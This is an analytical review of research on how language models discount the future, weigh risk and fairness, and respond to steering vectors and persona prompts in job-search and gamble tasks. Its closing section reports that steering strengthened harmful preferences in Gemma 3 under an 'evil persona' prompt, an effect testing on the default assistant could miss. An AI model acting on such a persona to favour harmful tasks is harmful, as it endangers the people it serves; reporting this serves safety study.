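*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used a more direct measure, a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later, and got nearly the opposite result. The questionnaire's discount rate k makes an amount A that arrives in D days worth A/(1 + kD) today. Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B all had an estimated k of 0.0016, which makes $100 in ten days worth about $98 now. At a daily discount factor of 0.8, near the top of the job-search range, the same $100 would be worth about $11.

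Language models look about ten times as patient as people on the questionnaire, but far less patient than people in the job search. The two studies tested different models, so the difference in measurement may not account for the entire gap. But the questionnaire states both amounts and the delay, which leaves the model with much less to calculate than in the job search. Steering also changed the questionnaire results in the expected direction. When Qwen3 models answered as a person dependent on heroin, the discount rate k rose about 1.6 times. In the original human data, k was roughly twice as high for heroin users as for other people.

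However, direct questions don't guarantee orderly answers. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models similar choices over many combinations of amount and delay. A chooser with ordinary time preferences should become more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grows and the delay shrinks. Most of the models, including several that reasoned before answering, did not follow this pattern. Qwen3-4B showed weak or irregular trends, even though 89% of its questionnaire answers had counted as consistent. A short questionnaire can miss irregularities that a denser set of questions exposes, so some of the instability probably isn't specific to McCall's model.

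How a preference is estimated can change the result even when the choices stay the same. In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025), which did not concern language models, adding response times raised the estimated discount factor for almost 90 of 100 agents. But the change was slight, far too small to make a human level of patience look like a discount factor of 0.5.

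### Where the randomness enters

The experimenter controls some of the noise in a language model's choices by setting the temperature, which Buchanan and Foster showed plays the role of λ in one-token answers. Their result should apply fairly well to the ordinary models in the job search, which write only a few formatting characters before "yes" or "no", but less well to the reasoning models.

Suppose each extra dollar of wage raises the logit for "yes" by 0.1 relative to the logit for "no", and the two are equal at $200. The model then accepts an offer of $180 about 12% of the time at a temperature of 1, 2% at 0.5, and 27% at 2. Its reservation wage is $200 at all three temperatures, but trembling-hand errors become more frequent as the temperature rises. Cook and colleagues do not state the temperature they used, so it is hard to tell how much of the randomness in the job-search answers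 came from the models and how much from the temperature setting.

A constant bias towards "yes" would do more damage, because it moves the reservation wage. If the model in this example added 2 to the logit for "yes" regardless of the offer, it would switch at $180 instead of $200. With a $100 benefit, its implied discount factor would fall from 0.83 to 0.72, so a tendency to agree would be mistaken for impatience.

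Leanings of this kind are common in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio task, where models favor an option because of its position. The researchers presented each pair of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times. Models never did this when one portfolio was better in every respect, but they did it in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk and in 42% of pairs that they should have valued about equally. Irrelevant features therefore matter most when a model is nearly indifferent, as it is when an offer is close to its reservation wage. Buchanan and Foster were able to cancel the effect of position by averaging the two orders. A job-search experiment could do something similar by asking whether the model accepts the offer in half the trials and whether it refuses in the other half.

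Their robustness checks also show that a well-designed measure can give similar estimates when the questions change. They replaced their chosen portfolio pairs with a random set and estimated each open model's risk aversion again. No estimate changed by more than about 12%, although the models' sensitivity to differences in value rose by as much as 47%. The job-search estimates, by contrast, often changed substantially with the benefit and the average wage.

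Better measurement removed the dependence on which portfolios the researchers paired, but the preference still depended on the prompt. When the same portfolios appeared in a compact table instead of sentences, Llama 3.1 8B's risk-aversion estimate fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is almost indifference to risk. Asking the model to reason before choosing reduced the estimate to 0.0050 and made its choices almost five times as responsive to value.

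Planning can also be mistaken for patience. In the model that Abels and colleagues fit to their games, a player who looks only one round ahead makes the same choices as one who looks further ahead but gives later rounds no weight. In the job search, either kind of worker would accept any offer above the benefit. If a language model answered this way on 30% of questions and used a sensible reservation wage on the rest, it would accept 30% of the offers between the benefit and that wage. The switching model would count those acceptances as trembling-hand errors, although each followed from a consistent rule.

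### Beliefs that look like preferences

Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, and most of these estimates assume that the model's beliefs match the numbers in its prompt. A model might have a discount factor of 0.88 but act as if wages varied by $25 instead of $50. Very good offers would then seem less likely, so with a $150 benefit it would accept wages as low as about $205 instead of $224. An analyst who assumed that it had used the correct spread would estimate its discount factor at 0.76. This mistake is realistic because most models' reservation wages barely changed with the spread.

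*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem by asking models about their beliefs separately from their decisions. The researchers gave models descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or one of two paediatric conditions. In one conversation, a model estimated the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the patient as ill or not ill, or deferred the decision. The researchers combined the two answers to estimate how heavily the model weighed a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral.

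The separate question is necessary because we can infer little about those weights from a diagnosis alone. If p is the probability of illness, declaring the patient ill makes sense when a missed illness is at least (1 − p)/p times as bad as a false alarm. A model that declares the patient ill when it believes the probability is 20% must therefore consider a missed illness at least four times as bad as a false alarm. If it believes the probability is 50%, it need only consider a missed illness at least as bad.

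The table shows how often each model's decision matched the one implied by its estimated weights and the probability. For the second and third columns, the researchers also included a probability in the decision prompt and estimated the weights again.

| Model | No probability in the prompt | Model's own earlier estimate | Reference probability from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
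| GPT-5, high thinking | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |

The second column is the most interesting because the model receives only its own estimate, with no outside information. GPT-5 with high thinking became perfectly consistent in this condition, so much of its earlier inconsistency probably came from failing to use that estimate when it decided, or from using a different one. Random errors in the reported probabilities had little effect, since shifting them by about 10% changed the estimated weights by at most 2.5%. However, these scores can make a model that nearly always defers look better than it is, because such a policy is easy to fit.

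Supplying the probability also changed the estimated weights. Models deferred less, as if deferring now carried a larger penalty. This complicates the test that tells a job seeker the value of waiting, because the extra information could also change how the model weighs the present against the future.

Steering was imprecise even when beliefs were measured. Yamin and colleagues stated in the prompt how bad each outcome was and then estimated the models' weights again. The weights usually moved in the right direction, but some moved too little and others too far. GPT-5's weights moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high thinking and 25% with minimal thinking. DeepSeek R1 was the most prone to moving in the wrong direction.

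The researchers then calculated how much steering would have reduced the loss from each model's errors if the model had adopted the stated weights exactly. These predicted reductions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual ones. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers instead used the weights implied by the steered model's choices. So most of the shortfall came from models adopting the stated weights imperfectly, and much less came from random choices. Each case was a single decision about one patient, so steering can miss its target even when the model has no future periods to consider.

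### Comparing reservation wages with discount factors

If the conversion creates much of the instability in job search, the raw reservation wages should be steadier than the discount factors calculated from them. The rival explanations don't require this. The published regressions fit the prediction, with scenario features explaining 83% to 93% of the variation in reservation wages but only 8% to 60% of the variation in discount factors. For Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, the share falls from 83% to 8%.

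That comparison favours the explanation but doesn't settle it. A model with a constant discount factor and a little random error would also produce a low percentage, because the scenario would have no real variation to explain. But its estimates would lie close together, whereas the actual ones had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3. The comparison also gives reservation wages a built-in advantage, because the experiments varied the average wage and any sensible rule follows it. A fairer test would predict a model's answers in new scenarios, once from a fixed discount factor and once from a fixed simple rule, such as a certain share of the average wage, and compare how many answers each predicts correctly.

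For steering, the equivalent is to report the change in the reservation wage in dollars alongside the change in the discount factor. If a patience vector shifts reservation wages by similar amounts across scenarios, its apparent unreliability comes largely from converting wages into discount factors, but not if the dollar shifts are as erratic as the changes in the discount factor.

Two of the job-search results would hold however patience was estimated. The first is that nearly every model sometimes accepted an offer below the benefit, which is a mistake at any discount factor. Temperature or a leaning towards "yes" could cause some of these acceptances, and the average-wage rule would cause more whenever the benefit exceeded the average wage.

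The second is Gemma 3's failure to respond to the risk vector. Within a single scenario, a higher reservation wage always means a higher discount factor, so the conversion can exaggerate or shrink a change but can't erase it. At Gemma 3's typical discount factor of 0.82, a $10 change in the reservation wage would move the estimate by about 0.07 in the example with a $150 benefit, which should be visible on a graph. Steering could have pushed some reservation wages below the benefit, where they would drop out of the estimates, and the raw acceptance rates would show whether this happened. If it didn't, the vector did not change what Gemma 3 accepted.

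## The explanation that patience is harder to steer than fairness

The job search differs from the dictator game in two ways. It has future periods, and Cook and colleagues try to steer patience in it rather than fairness. If a language model's patience is harder to steer than its fairness, control vectors would work less well in the job search even if the extra periods did not make steering harder.

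A full comparison needs four cells. Cook and colleagues' control-vector experiments fill two of them:

| | One-shot choice | Multi-period problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Offers usually moved in the intended direction | Not tested |
| Patience or risk tolerance | Not tested | Some models responded strongly, others not at all |

The two results sit in opposite corners, so they share neither a preference nor a task.

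Abels and colleagues' persona prompts partly fill the top-right cell. The prompts, which told models whose payoffs to care about, worked roughly as well in games of up to five rounds as in one-shot questions, so this kind of steering doesn't necessarily fail when rounds are added. But the study used prompts instead of control vectors, and its games required less calculation than the job search.

The bottom-left cell matters more here. It includes a choice between $50 today and $80 next month, because the money arrives later but there are no further decisions to make. It also includes a choice between a gamble and a sure payment.

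### Why patience might resist a control vector

Cook and colleagues suspect that models represent some preferences too diffusely for a control vector to capture. A control vector adds the same numbers to a model's activations for every question, which works well if the preference always lies along the same direction. But suppose patience lies along (1, 0) in questions about savings and (0, 1) in questions about jobs. Averaging the two gives (0.5, 0.5). In a question about jobs, this vector pushes half as hard as it should toward patience and equally hard in an irrelevant direction.

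Fairness is also an easier target for a steering vector. In the dictator game, the fair offer is always half the pot and the selfish offer is zero, so the vector only has to move the model between two familiar answers. A patient job seeker has no fixed answer, because the right reservation wage depends on the scenario.

A further problem is that Cook and colleagues could not tell whether the models treated the job search as a matter of patience or of risk. If a vector changes both, the effects can cancel. In the earlier two-period example, with an $80 benefit, a $100 offer today and an even chance of $100 or $200 tomorrow, a worker who cares only about average income should refuse today's offer if their discount factor is above 0.4. A more cautious worker might value money by its logarithm, so that going from $100 to $200 matters as much as going from $200 to $400. This worker should refuse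 only if the discount factor is above

(ln 100 − ln 80) / (½ × (ln 200 − ln 100)) ≈ 0.64

Now suppose a patience vector raises a model's discount factor from 0.5 to 0.6 but also makes it this cautious, perhaps because texts often describe patient people as careful. The model would switch from refusing the offer to accepting it. A researcher would conclude that the vector had made the model less patient, when it had made the model both more patient and more cautious.

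### Where a model represents time

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* offers the closest look at whether patience is diffuse. It studies Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small 36-layer model that answers without a separate reasoning stage, to find which layers deal with the choice between sooner and later.

One method was the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. The researchers gave the model pairs of options such as "Firefighting and troubleshooting" and "Culture-building and capability development", which differ in time horizon but contain no time words. A probe trained on the activations at layer 26 could tell short-term from long-term options 99.2% of the time. This shows that the model represents the distinction clearly, but not which option it prefers, because the probe only detects which kind of option the text describes.

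Activation patching tests which parts of a model cause its answer. In one example, the model could take $20,000 in six months or $500,000 in ten years. It took the $20,000 when the prompt included an instruction to choose whatever brought the greatest benefit within eight months, and the $500,000 when the prompt didn't. The researchers copied activations from the run with the instruction into the run without it, one layer at a time, to see where the answer changed. Copying them at layer 20 had little effect, but at layer 24 it reversed the answer almost completely. Across 71 pairs of prompts, the attention component of layer 24 had the largest effect, followed by components in layers 35, 31 and 21.

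The researchers conclude that temporal preference is localisable, since four methods pointed to layers 17 to 35. But that range covers about half the network, and the same layers also carry unrelated information, such as whether a chain of reasoning contains errors. A faster, gradient-based method attributed the preference to many components, and the researchers leave open whether this reflects the model or the method. The evidence partly counts against Cook and colleagues' suspicion, because a few components matter much more than the rest, but it doesn't show that patience is confined to a small part of the network.

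Most of the patching evidence also concerns deadlines. Both prompts stated one in 57 of the 71 pairs. The ten pairs with no deadline in either prompt come closer to measuring the model's own patience. In those pairs, the effects were weaker and came mainly from a few attention components in layers 21 and 22.

The shape of the representation may be a bigger obstacle than its spread. Time horizons from seconds to centuries form ordered clusters along a curve in the model's activations. Between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply, the model reduces this graded information to something close to a binary preference for sooner or later. A steering vector moves activations in a straight line, which can switch a binary preference but follows a curve only for a short distance. Steering might therefore change a choice between two payments more easily than it adjusts a reservation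 wage by a few dollars.

### Steering towards the long term

The researchers made a steering vector from the pairs without time words by subtracting the model's average activations for short-term options from those for long-term options. They added the vector at different layers while the model processed 20 new questions, then compared the probabilities it gave to the wording of each option. One of their questions was whether innovation should aim for products to ship this quarter or technologies that matter in 20 years.

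The score is the average log-probability per token of the long-term option minus that of the short-term one. It rose from 0.17 without steering to 1.39 with the best combination of layer and strength. This increase of 1.22 means the long-term wording became about e^1.22 ≈ 3.4 times as probable relative to the short-term wording, per token. The model did not have to choose between the options, so this doesn't mean it would pick the long-term one 3.4 times as often.

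Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, even though the probe worked best at layer 26. At a strength of 20, the vector raised the score by 0.55 when added at layer 19 but by only 0.23 at layer 26. A researcher who chose layer 26 because the concept was easiest to read there would have lost more than half the effect and might have concluded that the preference was hard to steer. This probably doesn't explain the resistant models in the job search, because Cook and colleagues describe adding their vectors at every step of the network.

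Steering also changed the model's advice on 13 open-ended questions. When asked how a team should handle a major challenge, the model emphasised resilience and shared purpose under long-term steering, and immediate communication and deadlines under short-term steering. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the answers from −10 (short-term) to +10 (long-term). Depending on the layer and strength of steering, the average rating rose by up to 2.7 points or fell by up to 5.7. At a strength of 60, the output became incoherent.

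The vector moved the model's outlook in both directions, but none of these tests involved choosing between amounts of money. A model that talks more about the long term might still take $20 today over $55 next week. The researchers did not apply the vector to the questions that would have tested this, so its effect on such choices is unknown. They call their evidence that steering can shift temporal preference suggestive, which seems right.

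### How stable patience is in one-shot choices

Even without steering, one-shot patience can vary a great deal with the method of asking. On the 27-question questionnaire, Qwen3-4B had a discount rate k of 0.0025. The researchers then looked for its indifference points. They kept the immediate sum S and the delay of D days fixed, and varied the later sum until they found the amount X at which the model changed its answer. The discount rate at that point is

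k = (X/S − 1) / D

The median was 0.018, about seven times the questionnaire estimate, which makes $100 in ten days worth about $85 now instead of $98.

Asking the model to reason first made it much less willing to wait. In 17 of the 27 questions, it chose the immediate sum even when the later one was 20 times as large. For example, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, citing immediate access to the money. Yet its average k fell from 0.076 to 0.043 because the average left out questions without an indifference point, much as the job search results left out some experiments.

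The researchers had switched off random sampling, so the same prompt would always produce the same answer, and sampling noise can't explain these results. The difficulty of planning several decisions ahead can't explain them either, because each question involved only one decision.

Persona prompts did not reliably control patience either. The heroin-user persona had the expected effect when the models answered directly, but when Qwen3-8B reasoned in that role, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 questions and even preferred $54 in 117 days to $54 today. Its reasoning was that delaying gratification might help with recovery, so the same description had evoked a different stereotype. Biographies may work poorly in the job search for the same reason, though Cook and colleagues' personas were much less specific about self-control.

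The researchers also gave 30 models 960 versions of an investment question. The model could take $20,000 in six months or a larger sum, between $100,000 and $500,000, in ten years. The versions varied the framing, the labels, the order of the options and the deadline, which had ten conditions ranging from no deadline to 50 years. The table shows how often five of the models chose the ten-year option when there was no deadline.

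| Model | Ten-year option listed second | Ten-year option listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |

The first three models have a fairly stable preference for the larger sum. Haiku and Sonnet mostly pick whichever option comes second, so their overall averages of 62% and 55% are poor measures of patience. A steering experiment that always listed the options in the same order could start from 94% or 17% in the same model, depending on that order, and could shift it far in only one direction.

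The stable models may look steadier than they are because the later sums are so generous. Even $100,000 amounts to a return of about 18% a year over the extra nine and a half years. GPT-5.4 was the most sensitive of the models the researchers compared in detail. It chose the ten-year option 62.5% of the time at $100,000 and every time at $300,000, as one would expect if it weighed the reward against the delay.

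Deadlines of one, two or five years made the task harder for many models. Only the six-month option could pay out in time, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the ten-year option about half the time because of the order in which the options were listed. With a two-year deadline, it almost always took the first option and changed its answer every time the researchers swapped the two. Several large commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. These questions test whether a model can apply a deadline more than whether it is patient, since money that arrives too late is the wrong choice at any discount factor. But they show that a model can be consistent in one time-related choice and follow the order of the options in another that differs by a single sentence.

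### Steering one-shot gambles

The evidence is stronger for risk, the other concept that Cook and colleagues targeted in the job search. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) built a vector from Gemma 2 9B's own choices. They asked the model to choose between two gambles, each with some chance of paying $0, $50 or $100. After each choice, they kept the chosen gamble, replaced the other with a random one and asked again, for 3,000 choices in total.

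Gambles that the model likes survive longer and appear more often in this sequence. If π is how often a gamble appears in the long run, the method assumes that the model chooses gamble A over gamble B with probability

P(A) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

This is the random utility model again, with π proportional to e^(v/λ). The procedure therefore maps the model's preferences over all the gambles, but it can't separate the strength of those preferences from choice noise.

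The researchers then asked Gemma how appealing each gamble was and recorded its activations. They fitted a regression to predict the preferences from the activations, and used its coefficients as the steering vector. For comparison, they built a second vector from the amounts Gemma said it would pay for each gamble, and a third by contrasting words such as "danger" and "gamble" with words such as "safety" and "caution".

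They tested all three vectors on four new choices, such as an 80% chance of winning $4,000 against a sure $3,000, and an 80% chance of losing $4,000 against a sure loss of $3,000. The two vectors based on Gemma's own answers made it more willing to gamble at positive strengths and less willing at negative ones. The contrast-word vector had little effect. Someone who had tried only that vector might have concluded that Gemma's risk preference couldn't be steered.

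This matters for the job search because Cook and colleagues also built their vectors from contrasts in wording. Their method is more careful than comparing isolated words, since each pair of prompts shares the same story, and it worked for fairness. Still, the risk vector may have failed to steer Gemma 3 because the vector itself was flawed. A vector fitted to the offers Gemma 3 accepted and refused would better test whether the preference is hard to steer.

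Zhu and colleagues chose the best layer for each vector using the same four gambles on which they report results, so the effects may be somewhat overstated. Those layers were also close to the output, where a vector might simply favour one answer letter. The risky option is A in their example prompt, and if it was A in all four gambles, a vector that favoured "A" would appear to increase risk-taking. But the vector fitted to Gemma's choices was also better than the contrast-word vector at changing the model's ratings of 150 real-world risks, such as bungee jumping. Those ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7, so a preference for the letter A can't explain that result.

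Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, measured the limits of such steering. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a choice between a sure 50 tokens of game money and a 50% chance of n tokens, and raised n until the model switched to the gamble. Someone who cares only about the average payoff should switch at 100. The unsteered model switched at about 125, so it was mildly risk-averse.

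One way to describe the model's attitude to risk is to value x tokens at x^r, where r below 1 means it avoids risk and r above 1 means it seeks risk. At the switching point, 50^r = ½ × n^r, so r = ln 2 / ln(n/50).

| Switching point | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 0.50 |
| 125 tokens (unsteered) | 0.76 |
| 100 tokens | 1.00 |
| 70 tokens | 2.06 |
| 30 tokens | None |

The researchers trained a probe to distinguish trials where the model gambled from those where it played safe, and used the probe's direction as a steering vector. By adjusting the steering strength, they could place the switching point almost anywhere between 30 and 200 tokens, with an average error of about two tokens. Choice noise could not explain this, because it does not move the switching point.

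At 30 tokens, however, the model takes a gamble whose best outcome is worse than the sure payment. This is the same kind of mistake as accepting a wage below the unemployment benefit, so a switching point below 50 isn't a taste for risk. The vector may be pushing the model towards the risky answer regardless of the prize. It may also make prizes seem larger to the model, because the unsteered model mostly gambled when the prize was large and the probe could have learned to recognise large prizes. Testing the vector on gambles with a different structure, as Zhu and colleagues did, would help distinguish these possibilities.

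Prompts gave much less control over the same choice. Telling the model to be "barely risky" had no effect, while "slightly risky" moved the switching point to 20–25 tokens. Fan and colleagues also showed the model worked examples with reasoning, and varied how many of them ended in taking the gamble, from none to all. The switching point stayed between 97 and 101 tokens throughout. The average payoffs are equal at 100 tokens, so the model may have learned from the examples to calculate averages instead of copying the attitude to risk.

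The same method did work in the ultimatum game, where the model had to accept or reject a share of 100 tokens. Changing the mix of examples moved the lowest offer it would accept between about 10 and 40 tokens. Both games involve a single decision, so the preference, or at least the kind of game, made a difference even with the number of periods fixed. But the difference depended on the steering method. The probe vectors covered a wider range in the lottery than in the ultimatum game, where the researchers' targets ran only from 30 to 60 tokens. One would expect the opposite if risk were inherently harder to steer than fairness.

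### Testing the same preference in both tasks

The one-shot results make it unlikely that risk preferences are generally hard to steer. They could still be hard to steer in Gemma 3, which none of these experiments steered. But Gemma 3 was also hard to steer towards fairness, so the cause is more likely to be the model, or the way Cook and colleagues built their vectors, than patience or risk.

The explanation remains open for patience. It accounts better for the unstable discount factors than for the failures of steering, since some models are already inconsistent when they make a single choice about time. The extra periods may add to that inconsistency.

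If patience itself is the obstacle, it should resist steering equally in one-shot and multi-period tasks. Testing this requires a one-shot choice that resembles the job search as closely as possible. The prompt could offer a worker $200 a day starting today, or $150 today and a guaranteed x dollars a day starting tomorrow. The chance of dying would be the same as in the job search, but there would be no random wages and no later offers to consider. A worker who is indifferent between the two has a discount factor of

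β = 50 / (x − 150)

At x = $220, the discount factor β is about 0.71. In the earlier job-search example with a $150 benefit, the same β gives a reservation wage of about $200, so the two tasks measure patience in the same unit.

Researchers could then apply one patience vector, at the same strengths, to both the task with guaranteed wages and the search task. If the vector moved β by a similar amount in both tasks, or failed in both, that would support the explanation that patience is harder to steer than fairness. If it worked with guaranteed wages but not in the search, the cause would have to be something the search adds, such as the harder calculation or the uncertainty about future offers.

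Filling the remaining empty cell requires a fairness problem with many periods. Each day, the model could receive an offer that divides a fixed daily income between itself and another worker, and accepting would make that division permanent. A fairness vector should make the model wait for a more equal division. If patience is the only obstacle, the vector should work about as well as it does in the dictator game, even though the model would again have to decide whether to wait.

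## The explanation that models have no stable preference to carry over

A hard calculation, an unsuitable measure or a badly built vector can hide a preference only if the model has one, and a sceptic would say it doesn't. On this view, a language model recognises the type of question and gives an answer that suits it. It splits money evenly when asked to divide it, picks the most profitable price in a trading problem, and accepts a job offer that clears some plausible threshold. No general preference for fairness or patience produces these answers, so steering has no preference to carry from one task to the next.

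A sceptic can accept that models answer consistently and still deny that they have a stable preference. A language model that splits money evenly out of habit will look perfectly consistent at any size of pot, and a random utility model will fit its offers with little noise. Steering can also look effective if it only switches the language model between two stock answers, such as giving half and giving nothing, that aren't available in the job search.

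### Recognising the textbook problem

Cook and colleagues found that models recognise some of these problems. Many identified McCall's job search at once, and in the dictator game their written reasons drew on the literature about the ultimatum game. When the researchers pressed Phi 4 on why it hadn't kept the money, it defended its offer as closer to how people behave. Cook and colleagues compare such a model to an economics student who gives the standard result instead of responding to the incentives in the problem.

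But recall of the textbook can't fully explain why most models offered about half in the dictator game. A model that repeated the experimental findings would offer about 28%, the human average, and one that repeated the theory would offer nothing. The models may have confused the game with the ultimatum game or applied a general rule about sharing, and in either case they matched the question to something broader than the dictator game.

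Masking is meant to stop a model from recalling a memorised answer. If the model's choices stay the same in a new story, recall is a less likely cause, but if they change, the norms of the new story may be responsible instead. Cook and colleagues adapted their disguises for the job search from research on simulated trading markets, which a model might also recognise from its training data. Some disguises also change the question. In one of the landlord stories, the user is a tenant who wants to know how large a rent reduction the landlord will offer. The model must then predict someone else's behaviour, so a low answer is not evidence that the model itself is selfish.

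A better test of recognition would run one prompt many times and compare the runs where the model names the problem with those where it doesn't. Cook and colleagues did not try to separate knowledge from preference. They also mention an opposite remedy that Gui and Toubia proposed in 2023, which is to tell the model exactly how the experimental conditions differ so that it doesn't guess at missing details.

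### How the answer options change the answer

If a model has no settled values, small changes to the format of a question should change the values it appears to have. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was the standard deviation of average human answers across 15 countries. Sampling noise is an unlikely cause, since the researchers set the temperature to zero and averaged three runs.

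They also had the models compare cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in contrasting tones. One of the six contrasts was between a long-term and a short-term outlook. Asking a model to give its reasons first, or changing its role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach, affected this contrast more than any other. The result gives no reason to expect attitudes to time to be unusually stable, though liking a letter with a long-term tone isn't the same as being patient with money.

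Earlier research made GPT-4o choose between saving people in different countries and concluded that it valued the lives of some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. GPT-4o again favoured some countries when it answered on a four-point scale with no middle option, but it chose "no preference" every time when a fifth, neutral option was added.

This shows that a forced choice can make a model look far more opinionated than it would otherwise. The forced ranking may still be meaningful, because random tie-breaking should have given every country about the same score. GPT-4o may have had slight leanings that it expressed only when it couldn't decline, or it may have learned that neutrality is the acceptable answer.

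Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of neutral options on a larger scale in *Mind the Gap*. They asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should take priority when they conflict, and used the answers to rank 16 values for each model. They then built a second ranking from each model's choices in 3,000 detailed dilemmas and compared the two using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

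When the models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between their answers to the two varied widely from model to model. It usually rose when they could answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract questions but still had to choose in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

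The low figures are weaker evidence against stable preferences than they seem. The rankings exclude neutral answers, so they rest on very few answers when a model stays neutral in most dilemmas. A thoughtful person might also say "it depends" when asked whether privacy outranks truthfulness. The results count against a fixed order of values that applies everywhere, but a model without one could still weigh values sensibly in each case.

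Mahajan and colleagues then tried to steer each model with its own values by putting its stated ranking in the system prompt and telling it to always favor the higher-ranked value. This often made the match worse, including throughout the Claude family. A few models, including Gemma 3 4B, improved modestly. The researchers cite earlier work in which similar prompts improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six, so a longer list may be harder to follow.

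The prompt also gave a strict order of 16 values even to a model that had answered "it depends" to most pairs, with the order built from its remaining answers. Even a model that followed the prompt perfectly would not reproduce that order in its scored choices. Suppose one action serves the values ranked 1 and 16, and the other serves those ranked 2 and 3. The rule favours the first action, so the scoring credits value 16 with a win over values 2 and 3. This would limit the correlation after steering, although it doesn't obviously explain why the match would fall below its unsteered level.

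### Choosing tasks and then doing them

A model that answers a survey question doesn't have to act on its answer. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, required each model to do what it chose. They tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4.

In one experiment, models chose between completing a set number of items and completing twice as many, such as converting 40 temperatures or 80. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. Models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks with the same length of output, and the difference was larger in more capable models. This is hard for a sceptic to explain, because there is no well-known problem about how many temperatures to convert, and a helpful assistant would presumably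 not avoid dull work.

In a second experiment, each model chose one question to answer from each pair it was given. The researchers checked sets of three questions for circular choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Random choices would be circular a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are circular. Models that scored higher on a general intelligence index made fewer circular choices (a correlation of −0.67) and had stronger preferences (a correlation of 0.51).

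Some of this improvement came from models being less influenced by the order of the options. Without the models with the strongest position bias, the correlation between capability and circular choices was still −0.60, but the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, which used work tasks from different industries, the correlation was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. So coherence probably rises with capability, but less clearly than the headline figures suggest.

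A sceptic can partly answer even the stronger results, because a model that sorts questions into types consistently will also rank them consistently. The models' preferences over question types were similar, with a typical correlation of about 0.8 between any two models, as one might expect if they had learned the same associations from similar training. Wang and colleagues also kept the format of the choice largely fixed, so they did not test whether the rankings would hold under the kind of changes Khan and colleagues made.

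For a longer task, it also matters whether preferences add up. The job-search formula assumes they do, since it sums the wages from each period. A small experiment with GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 offers some evidence that they do. The models first chose between single tasks from a list of twelve that included writing a poem, designing a water filter and doing nothing. They then chose between sequences of two tasks, without carrying them out. A sequence's rating tended to rise with the sum of its two tasks' ratings.

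The sums were only approximate. Haiku rated many single tasks above doing nothing but rated sequences of the same tasks below it, perhaps because a second task added more work than appeal. The response format also changed the size of the ratings for single tasks, but not whether a task rated above or below doing nothing.

### A preference vector that follows the persona

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a general signal for how much a model favours an option inside Gemma 3 27B, the model that had resisted steering in the job search. One might not expect to find such a signal if the model only matched answers to types of question. Their preference vector comes from a regression on the model's activations, much like Zhu and colleagues' vector for gambles, but it predicts Gemma's choices between pairs of tasks from a pool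 of 6,000.

The predictions correlated at 0.87 with Gemma's preferences over new tasks, and at 0.83 when the researchers left a whole topic, such as mathematics, out of the fitting. To steer a choice, they added the vector to the activations for one task's text and subtracted it from those for the other. Gemma then chose the favoured task about 99% of the time, compared with about 1% when the signs were reversed. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

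Gemma 3 is therefore not resistant to steering in general. The results may differ because the preference vector was fitted to Gemma's own choices, or because the steering pushed the two options in opposite directions. Cook and colleagues did neither. However, making one option more attractive doesn't necessarily make a model more patient. The preference vector could lead Gemma to refuse a job offer without making it give more weight to future wages.

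The vector seems to track what the current persona favours. By default, it scored benign tasks an average of 4.5 points above harmful ones. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil persona, the vector scored harmful tasks 1.2 points higher than benign ones. The scores from a similar regression, fitted to a separate model's encoding of the same text, did not reverse.

The vector, fitted only to default choices, predicted the evil persona's preferences weakly, with a correlation of +0.24. Those preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the default ones. Steering transferred much better, moving the chance of choosing a given task from about 5% to about 95% across six personas.

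In open-ended conversations, the same steering made the evil persona more evil but did not have this effect on the default assistant. A steering vector can therefore still influence choices in a new context but push them towards different ends. A developer who tested the vector only on the default assistant could miss this harmful effect.

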